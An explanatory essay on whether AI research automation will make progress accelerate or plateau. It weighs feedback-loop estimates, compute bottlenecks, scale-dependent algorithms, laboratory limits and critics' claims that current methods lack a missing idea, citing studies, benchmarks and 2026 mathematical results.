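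The actual increase is hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of just under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

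They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker. But a different value of r could reverse the conclusion. If software improves tenfold a year and r is 2.1, each point has to add only about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough.

### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

In September 2026, Naam calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself, mainly because of diminishing returns. By the estimate above, it would need to be only 1.8 times as strong.

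The same formula produces a gap like Naam's if human labour is only a small part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third, and research can substitute compute for labour fairly easily (σ = 1), then:

1. Making researchers four times as productive multiplies research effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6.
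2. Spread over 16 index points, that is an increase of 2.9% per point.
3. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.19, so the loop would have to be a little over 5 times as strong.

If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, the same calculation gives a loop strength of 0.09 and a gap of about 11. These inputs come from Cunningham and colleagues, not Naam, but they show how much the result depends on the weight of labour and on how much AI raises researchers' productivity.

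Naam's most direct evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. If a project needed ten such steps in a row and nobody corrected mistakes, it would succeed about 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). Based on benchmark scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach 80% success on four-hour tasks. Those are about 16 times as long as the research tasks OpenAI's models completed at that rate. He acknowledges that the benchmark tasks differ from OpenAI's research tasks.

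Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected in September to Anthropic's chart of how much research Claude leads, arguing that delegating tasks to AI doesn't necessarily speed up progress. For example, a team that used to run ten experiments a month might still run those ten itself and have AI run another 90. AI would then lead 90% of the experiments, but progress would barely change if the team had previously skipped those 90 because they were unlikely to teach it much. A chart of delegated work would show the same 90% if the extra experiments had sped up progress substantially.

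Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast. This partly answers the objection, because METR measured progress instead of delegation. The finding would also change one input to the loop, the extra research effort that each index point brings, but r and the relation between software and index points remain as uncertain as before.

Even a loop weaker than 1 can speed up research a good deal. If people and chips add one unit of growth, a loop of strength s returns s units, then s² units, and so on. The total is

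1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s).

A loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which corresponds to Naam's gap, would eventually make software progress only 11–25% faster than it would be without AI. METR's central estimate implies a much stronger loop. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling at Anthropic, it has made software progress about 2.2 times as fast, which implies a loop strength of nearly 0.6. The lower estimate, a 1.4-fold acceleration, implies about 0.4. On these figures, the loop would need to be roughly two to three times as strong to sustain itself, rather than the five to ten times implied by Naam's gap.

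This is a rough calculation. The full effect of a loop takes time to appear, so a large acceleration within one year might mean the loop is stronger than estimated. But larger training runs also produce better research assistants, and counting the contribution of those runs would lower the estimate.

### Whether discoveries have accelerated

A stronger loop should also produce useful discoveries faster. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this speedup in public records and found large differences between fields.

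The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly. This suggests many of the new discoveries matter less, though attackers may not have had time to use them.

In mathematics, researchers posted 743 papers on combinatorics in July 2026, up from 377 in January. More papers don't necessarily mean more important results. METR checked several long-established lists of open problems and counted three that people had solved with AI in 2026, which it considers weak evidence of acceleration.

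METR found no clear sign that progress in algorithmic efficiency, the field closest to AI research, has sped up. Stockfish, a chess program, has kept improving at about the same rate. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, training time has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for little of this. METR calls the result somewhat puzzling, since AI has set records on individual optimisation problems.

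Secrecy might explain the difference between fields, because companies can make money from a better training method and so have a good reason not to publish it. In that case, Anthropic's internal progress could be much faster than outsiders can tell from the public record. The difference may also partly reflect how much effort has gone into each field, since people have spent heavily on using AI to find security flaws.

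The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, where it went from useless to solving famous problems within a few years. He thinks both fields reward persistence and have many easy discoveries left. The public record up to August barely supports the comparison. Even similar results in AI research wouldn't settle whether AI can keep up as the research gets harder, since it could use up the easy discoveries in a burst and then slow down.

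### When falling returns become a plateau

Falling returns to research lead to a plateau only when research effort grows too slowly to offset them. If the supply of people and chips stopped growing, progress would depend on how much advances in AI were speeding up further AI research.

The table covers a scenario in which the numbers of people and chips stop growing when software efficiency is tripling every year. In it, λ, the exponent for research effort, and β, the exponent for the growing difficulty of ideas, are both 0.5, so r is 1.

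| Loop strength when other inputs stop growing | First doubling of efficiency | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI adds nothing) | 8 months | 2.5 years | 14 years |
| 0.2 (close to Naam's view) | 8 months | 23 months | 8 years |
| 0.55 (METR's central estimate) | 8 months | 14 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.9 | 8 months | 9 months | 10 months |

Each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the capability index. Naam uses a rule of thumb from Epoch AI under which this gain slightly less than doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete. The wait for the tenth doubling would therefore count as a plateau in the first two rows, though even the weakest loop would first bring several years of useful gains. If λ and β are both 1, r is unchanged, but the tenth doubling in the third row takes about ten years.

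If growth in chips and spending slows around the end of the decade, AI has a few years to strengthen the loop before then. Cunningham and colleagues think each index point is already worth more than it used to be, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If loop strength reached 0.9 by 2030, the end of input growth would barely be noticeable at first.

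A loop strength above 1 might not last, because AI helps with some parts of research more than others. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one step to almost nothing but can't improve the other, total efficiency at most doubles. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one part of the software used to train Gemini by 23%, but this shortened the whole training run by only 1%. Some parts also have a fixed limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its theoretical speed, no discovery can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the remaining parts.

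Even if AI progress kept accelerating, it would not necessarily be explosive. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time needed for each round of AI improving AI rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation of models took at least a month to train, progress might keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite.

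The loop can extend beyond software because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and those lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and others in which these economic loops add to the software loop, so the whole system could accelerate even if the software loop had a strength below 1. But building data centres and factories takes longer than changing an algorithm, so the economic loops could prevent a long plateau and still leave a few slow years before the new chips arrived.

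Automation would do least to prevent a plateau if better algorithms worked only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both start at 1 and T stops growing, making the algorithms ten times as good does not increase capability. There is some evidence for a milder version, since pretraining efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. To the extent that this pattern holds, AI could keep discovering better algorithms during a chip shortage, but developers would have to wait for more computing power to benefit from many of them.

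## Would the wait for experiments hold back automated researchers?

Finding better algorithms takes computing power too, because researchers usually have to train a model to learn whether a new method works. How much a fixed supply of chips would slow automated researchers depends on σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies and got two results with opposite implications.

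### Two estimates from the same companies

Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, how much computing power the company used for research, and the price of renting it. Computing power became much cheaper relative to labour over the period, so they could check how strongly the companies responded to the change.

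In the first version of their model, the inputs are people and raw computing power. The companies' computing power per employee rose by a much larger proportion than its relative price fell, which gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that the two inputs are good substitutes.

The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead. The largest training runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, so they probably couldn't replace experiments with more researchers. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

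The table applies the ceiling formula to these estimates, again with α = 0.5. It shows research effort as a multiple of today's if the supply of computing power or experiments stays fixed.

| What is scarce | σ | 10 times the researchers | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | 4.6 | 320,000 | none |
| Raw computing power, with prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 2.9 | 76 | about 325 |
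| Near-frontier experiments | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's checks. They describe the result as similar to their main one, but it is below 1 and so implies a ceiling, which the main estimate doesn't. The bottom row is also uncertain. With the larger of the two standard errors they report, σ could be slightly above 0.7, which would put the ceiling near 6.

The weakest number in the data is the computing power used for research. Whitfill and Wu set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of nine to one, 27 times the ratio Whitfill and Wu used, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of research. An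 error that stayed the same every year wouldn't matter, since σ depends only on changes. But if the true ratio moved a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant.

The same assumption makes a σ of zero hard to believe. If the number of experiments never changed and each needed a fixed number of researchers, the companies would have had no reason to hire more researchers. But they kept hiring rapidly, and it seems unlikely that all the new staff worked on products.

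OpenAI's more recent choices suggest the same thing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Automated researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so OpenAI was giving up experiments to get more AI labour. The share may have started very small, but the shift would make no sense if additional labour were worthless. The acceleration at Anthropic is also evidence against a σ of zero, unless AI has made each experiment more informative.

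Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates inconclusive. They would like companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomised compute budgets. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. But their answers would have to be very precise, because with α = 0.5, doubling the staff raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if σ is 1. With 100 times the staff, research effort would be five times as high if σ is 1 as it would be if σ is 0.5, so we could learn much more from an experiment that used cheap AI labour in place of people.

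### Getting more out of each chip

Tom Davidson argued in a 2025 note for Forethought that computing power probably wouldn't hold automated researchers back until software had improved a great deal. Economists have estimated how well labour replaces capital in other industries. Applied to AI research, their estimates imply that unlimited labour with fixed computing power could speed up progress by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on the estimate. For example, an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, from American manufacturing, gives a limit of about 6 times. Davidson finds any limit below 10 implausible for AI research and doubts any below 30.

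His main reason is that AI researchers can do more with the same resources in ways that a washing-machine factory can't. They can test ideas on smaller models, stop failing experiments early, speed up every part of the code, and choose better experiments. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The economists' estimates cover only additional workers, not smarter or faster ones.

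More efficient software also lets researchers run each experiment with less compute, though this wouldn't help if only experiments near the size of the largest training runs mattered. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips.

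He presents this as a rough note, and his views on the ceiling rest on conversations and judgement. He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, a thousand times as many researchers would make research about 10 times as fast, rather than 32 times as fast without a ceiling. The ceiling would therefore remove about two-thirds of automated researchers' potential speed fairly early, though they would still be extremely fast by today's standards. He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year. Tadepalli's newer work doesn't settle the matter, because his model leaves out the computing power for experiments.

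### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Davidson's point about the past ten years holds only if algorithms would have improved without larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that most of the measured improvement depended on those larger runs.

They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and looked for the source of the gains. First they removed individual improvements from a small transformer. Most of these had each saved less than half of the computing power. All the tested changes together, including the switch to transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

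They then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The advantage is 352-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and data added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

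One discovery can therefore look like a steady stream of discoveries, because its value grows each time companies train a larger model. If training runs stopped growing, that part of the gain would stop growing too. The exact figures are uncertain, because the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. The analysis also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

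The second worry is that researchers with small experiment budgets might not recognise such methods at all. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago study that concluded that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate. But in Gundlach's small tests the transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient, a larger gain than any other change measured, so a careful researcher could hardly have missed it.

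The rule for dividing computing power is a better example of the problem. Researchers derived the earlier, wrong rule from small experiments, where it performs about as well as the later one. But they also left some parameters out of their count and used an unsuitable training schedule. Better researchers might have avoided at least those two mistakes without a larger computer.

Scale-dependence also affects r, the returns to research effort. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses slightly different figures, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 if one counts the growth of training runs, but only every 13 months at a fixed scale of 10¹⁸ calculations. If research effort grew at the same rate in both cases, r at a fixed scale is about half the usual estimate. An r of 1, just enough to sustain a constant rate of progress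 on fixed hardware, would fall to about 0.5.

Forethought's notes also give a reason to expect faster progress. Each larger scale may make its own set of useful methods possible to test, so automated researchers with much bigger computers than today's might find many that nobody could have tested before. In that case, the past rate of discovery doesn't reliably show whether progress will speed up or slow down.

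Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies found methods suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do. This might restore some of the lost progress, but nobody has tested how much. James Tillman and Tom Davidson discussed the problem again on Forethought's podcast in November 2026, including what it means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. The data that would settle the question are inside the AI companies.

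### What AI does with a fixed budget

In 2026, several groups tested how well AI uses limited computing power for research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured experimental taste, the skill of designing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They created eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. For each attempt, a model or a human expert had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Participants only described their experiments, and the same AI model wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill made no difference.

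Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing power than the experts to reach the same result, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Among the leading models, this efficiency advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025.

Better taste raises the ceiling directly, because it has the same effect as a larger supply of experiments. If a 2.3-fold advantage also held in near-frontier research, progress could be 2.3 times as fast even if σ were zero. But the test had only eight problems, all with quick and clear feedback, and the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.4. Experiments on a single chip also can't test whether a model would recognise a method that helps only at large scale.

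The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. AI is quickly getting better at reaching the results a good researcher would find in 40 hours, but its ability to find better ones is improving far more slowly.

In other tests, most of which used older models, AI agents wasted much of their budgets. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents chose how to spend their computing power on pretraining experiments. Performance generally fell, and only GPT-5.4 improved. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long projects in which the agents spent less than half of their budget for AI use. One agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours and never tried another, although it had 110 hours left. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) found that agents repeatedly rediscovered the same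 bugs and got stuck in dead ends.

Poor judgement limited such agents more than the supply of chips did, and more money didn't help much either. Cunningham and colleagues report that when METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first but gained almost nothing after the first few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. *RSIGym* (2026) provides an environment where researchers can vary the total budget and keep everything else the same, which is the kind of test needed to measure how much additional computing power helps.

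Experiments therefore seem to limit how fast digital research can go, but that limit is probably well above today's speed. Even a low limit would at worst slow research down, unless the number of chips stopped growing and new ideas kept getting harder to find.

### Experiments in the physical world

Faster chips or better code can shorten a computer experiment, but they can't speed up a chemical reaction or the course of a disease. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the total time is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of a round. The durations in this table are only illustrative.

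| Experiment | One round | Ten rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small test model | 1 day | 10 days |
| Chemical reaction and analysis | 1 day | 10 days |
| Full-size training run | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Making and testing a prototype chip | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| Clinical trial with two-year follow-up | at least 2 years | at least 20 years |

AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing experiments better or simulating some of them. Robots could run hundreds of reactions at once, so chemistry would probably speed up a good deal. Medicine would be much harder to speed up. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but trials and approval took until December. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those are trials, instant thinking would save at most four years.

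Most of the known steps towards superintelligence don't need a laboratory. Researchers can use computers alone to develop training methods, make models cheaper to run, and organise groups of agents. Reed's argument that AI needs practice in the real world is convincing for skills such as running a factory or developing medicines, but much less so for improving software.

The answer also depends on whether superintelligence means an ability or the results of using it. An AI could plan and interpret clinical trials far better than any human research organisation without producing a cure much sooner, because both would have to wait for the trials to finish. Under the DeepMind researchers' definition, the AI would also have to finish perhaps ten times faster than the organisation, which is impossible for a problem that needs a five-year trial. If applied strictly to every problem, that condition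 would rule out superintelligence for reasons unrelated to intelligence. For most of medicine and chemistry, it makes more sense to treat the pace of laboratory work as a limit on what superintelligence could achieve in its first years.

Chip manufacturing is different because its results feed back into AI. Engineers have to make and test new chips and production processes before they can improve them further, so hardware research can't accelerate as much as software research. But factories could keep producing existing chips meanwhile, so the supply of computing power would still grow.

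## Is an idea still missing from today's way of building AI?

Faster experiments help only if one of them tests the right idea. Some prominent researchers believe that today's AI lacks something fundamental that nobody has yet worked out. They claim that a large neural network trained on collected data can't become superintelligent, whatever reinforcement learning, tools, stored notes or extra thinking time developers add to it. Of all the obstacles, this is the strongest candidate for stopping progress rather than slowing it, because companies can't schedule a discovery the way they can order more chips.

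Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus on a weaker claim, that the present method will not reach even human-level AI without additions such as better memory and the ability to keep learning. Many researchers are already working on these, and the DeepMind report treats them as evolutions of the method. A missing idea could cause a long plateau only if such evolutions aren't enough and AI needs a paradigm shift.

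### Three critics

Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in an interview with the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things. He wants AI to learn from video how the world behaves, and to plan by predicting the results of its actions. Predicting every pixel would be hopeless, so the system has to learn which details matter. For example, it should predict that a car approaching a red light will stop, and ignore how the leaves behind the car will move.

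Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on problems close to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He would combine the networks with explicit rules and symbols. Developers have partly done this, since the best systems now write programs and check proofs with separate software. In September, Marcus still disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, was AGI.

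The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also doubts that language models can scale to superintelligence, but he expects another kind of AI to get there. He takes the human brain as his example. People invented farming, writing and science without a teacher or a library, whereas a language model starts from what people have written down.

### Four alleged gaps

The clearest gap is in continual learning. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it doesn't get better at a job by doing it. Developers can't simply keep training it on each day's work, because new training tends to overwrite old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Instead they let the model keep notes, search documents and reread long records of its own work. Notes are fine for facts but work less well for skills, just as it's hard to learn the violin from a book.

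People also learn from far fewer examples. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is more than 50,000 times as many. The comparison is slightly unfair, because people also learn through their eyes and hands, and no single person learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages. Models can learn a new task from a few examples within a conversation, but they lose what they learned when the conversation ends. A method that made this quick learning permanent would close much of both gaps.

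Reliability looks more like a matter of degree. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step project without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. If it also catches and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and it will complete 61% of such projects. Better checking could make this improvement without a new idea.

But the training data may be one cause of mistakes. Genewein and colleagues point out that records of what people did are not enough to teach a model how to make decisions. Suppose a model learns from medical notes in which doctors prescribe antibiotics after looking at X-rays that aren't described in the notes. It may prescribe antibiotics to a new patient and then treat its own prescription as evidence of an infection. More notes of the same kind wouldn't help, though seeing the results of its own decisions might.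 The DeepMind researchers list this fault among several that might require major changes to the method, along with invented facts and vulnerability to hostile instructions hidden in documents. Newer models have improved on all of them to some degree.

The critics' case has weakened most on long-term planning. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about one hour. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence involves problems that occupy experts for ten years, or about 20,000 working hours each. Reaching that level would take just over ten more doublings, or three and a half to six years at the recent rate. That is a long extrapolation, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. A ten-year project also requires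 choices whose results take years to appear.

### What ARC-AGI-3 shows

ARC-AGI-3 tests several of these abilities together. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored only 0.5%, which was a serious objection to current AI. That objection became much weaker in less than six months, as Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard software for comparing models.

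The foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, and its score rose to 99.9%. In short games, then, good record-keeping can substitute for much of what continual learning would provide.

These scores don't show that a model can learn a profession over several years. Each game has a definite goal, and its designers made sure that people could solve it. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games since March, in which case the scores partly reflect practice. The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. But anyone who says the present method can't handle unfamiliar problems now has to specify which ones.

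### Concepts that nobody has had yet

Forming new concepts may be one of those problems. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that no AI system was close to forming humanlike abstractions. Models have since reached 98% on the first ARC test, a set of visual puzzles that require abstraction, but each puzzle has a pattern that its author already had in mind.

The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't go beyond them. Such AI would be unable to form new basic concepts. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes these as both summarising known patterns and letting people think of patterns they could not have considered before. Before Newton, for instance, people knew that apples fall and that the moon circles the earth, but had no concept of gravity that connected the two.

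The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report. His paper *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that computation is not a physical process in its own right, because physical quantities such as voltages vary continuously and stand for 0 or 1 only because somebody with experiences has divided them up that way. The DeepMind report extends this argument to claim that computation alone can't discover new concepts. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) notes that Lerchner's paper is about consciousness and that he does not speak for his employer.

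Even if Lerchner is right about consciousness, the claim about concepts doesn't easily follow. People chose the lowest-level symbols, such as the pixels of a camera image, but a machine might still build new concepts on top of them. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and its own games, so its way of judging positions can't have come from human players. The better question is whether machines can do the same where nobody can give them the rules.

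*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, divides discovery into three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and abduction invents a hypothesis that would explain the facts. He argues that AI has mastered induction and is quickly getting better at deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein had few relevant observations, so a system that only compresses large amounts of data would have had little to work with.

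Some evidence suggests that models can at least guess truths they have never seen. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared exactly once.

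The explanation starts from an old statistical rule. If 20% of the statements in a large sample occur only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next statement will be one that hasn't appeared before. A model whose probabilities match the data should therefore produce unseen statements about 20% of the time, and some will be true and others false. If a fraction γ of its plausible guesses are true, then

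discoveries per false guess = γ / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.5 the model makes one discovery for every false statement, and at γ = 0.1 it makes one for every nine false statements. Invented facts and discoveries come partly from the same source. Training a model never to guess would make it more reliable but less original, so it may be better to let it guess and have something else check the results. However, a new chemical formula is a new combination of known elements, so the experiments show that models can make discoveries within an existing set of concepts, which the abstraction barrier allows.

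### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose developers trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. The researchers think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. They are surely right, but no person of that time could have done it either.

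Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a fairer version, in which an AI is given everything known before 1911 and has to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry of curved spaces, so one person could take the remaining step with some help.

A few groups have begun to build models for this kind of test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. They report no such success so far. *GPT-1905*, whose training text doesn't cover special relativity, is even smaller, with 3.3 billion parameters trained on about 40 billion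 tokens.

Levine and colleagues' actual results are much more modest. They gave their historical models a few example programs in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years after the models' training data ends, and asked for new programs. The models managed only single-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Performance improved slowly with model size.

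A failure to discover relativity would prove little, because these models are so weak. Talkie's training set is less than a fiftieth the size of Llama 3.1's, and scanning errors reduce its value further. Training on uncorrected scans is only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They planned to release a larger model in the summer, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest of its kind.

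Success would be hard to interpret too, since later knowledge can leak into the training data. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, presumably from later books with the wrong date or old books with modern introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for leaks by asking models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals a leak. But a model might pick up a hint about curved space from a single footnote and still be unable to name any later event. The person who writes the question can also give away the answer, because they know which facts turned out to matter.

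Tests set in invented worlds avoid some of these problems, because a model can't remember laws that were made up for the test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tests current models on made-up physics and examines separate steps of discovery, such as turning a regularity into a rule that others can apply. But the designers wrote the laws, so the test only shows whether a model can find concepts that its designers already had.

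Researchers can also disguise real episodes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a small OpenAI model from 2025 to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the underlying concepts, for example relativity or an older theory based on the aether. The model was right in 87% of trials when it saw the real names, but in only 48%, no better than guessing, when the researchers renamed everything. It still got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. Memory can't fully explain the difference, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on two cases that the researchers had invented, so the names must also have helped in other ways. The study used a small model and only 60 trials per condition, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

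### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics provides stronger evidence, because the problems are real and nobody knew the answers. In September, OpenAI claimed that its AI had shown that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The table gives the status of the Navier–Stokes claim and others.

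| Claimed result | Status |
|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials | Human and AI contributions; anyone can check a counterexample with algebra software |
| Breakdown of a Navier–Stokes solution | Claimed by OpenAI; Genewein and colleagues call it a proof for the version in which an outside force acts on the fluid |
| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard some problems are for computers | Candidates only, from both OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude |
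| Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers | Proposed, with a version in Lean |
| The 722 manuscripts | Many include proofs in Lean; OpenAI says the others could contain errors |

Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof. If a proof passes, a faulty step is very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. They also have to judge whether the result matters, which may take years for hundreds of papers.

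If most of these results hold up, they refute the idea that AI can only repeat what it has read. They are weaker evidence that AI can come up with new concepts. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, such as calculus. It gives AI examples of the first two but none of the third. The paper was written in July, before OpenAI's announcements, but the claims in the table mostly answer questions that mathematicians had already posed.

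The categories can overlap. Shalyt and colleagues note that the first description of a black hole was technically one solution of Einstein's equations, yet it changed how physicists understood the whole theory. A long proof may likewise contain a construction that proves useful elsewhere. If mathematicians start using definitions from AI-written papers in their own work, that would be good evidence against the abstraction barrier.

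*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) supports the optimists with an analogy. In 1917, Einstein found that his equations did not allow a universe of constant size, so he added a term that did. Hubble's observations of 1929 showed that the universe was expanding, as the original equations had implied. A model built from human knowledge might likewise lead further than its inventors expect. But Einstein's equations already contained the concepts needed to describe the expansion, so the analogy makes surprising conclusions plausible without showing where new concepts would come from.

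### AI might find the missing idea

If an idea is missing, AI could help researchers look for it. In the earlier example, researchers had a 10% chance of finding it in any year, so the average wait was ten years. If AI lets them make five times as many equally good attempts, the yearly chance rises to 41% and the average wait falls to about two and a half years. If AI only tries variations of the present method, the average wait may stay at ten years.

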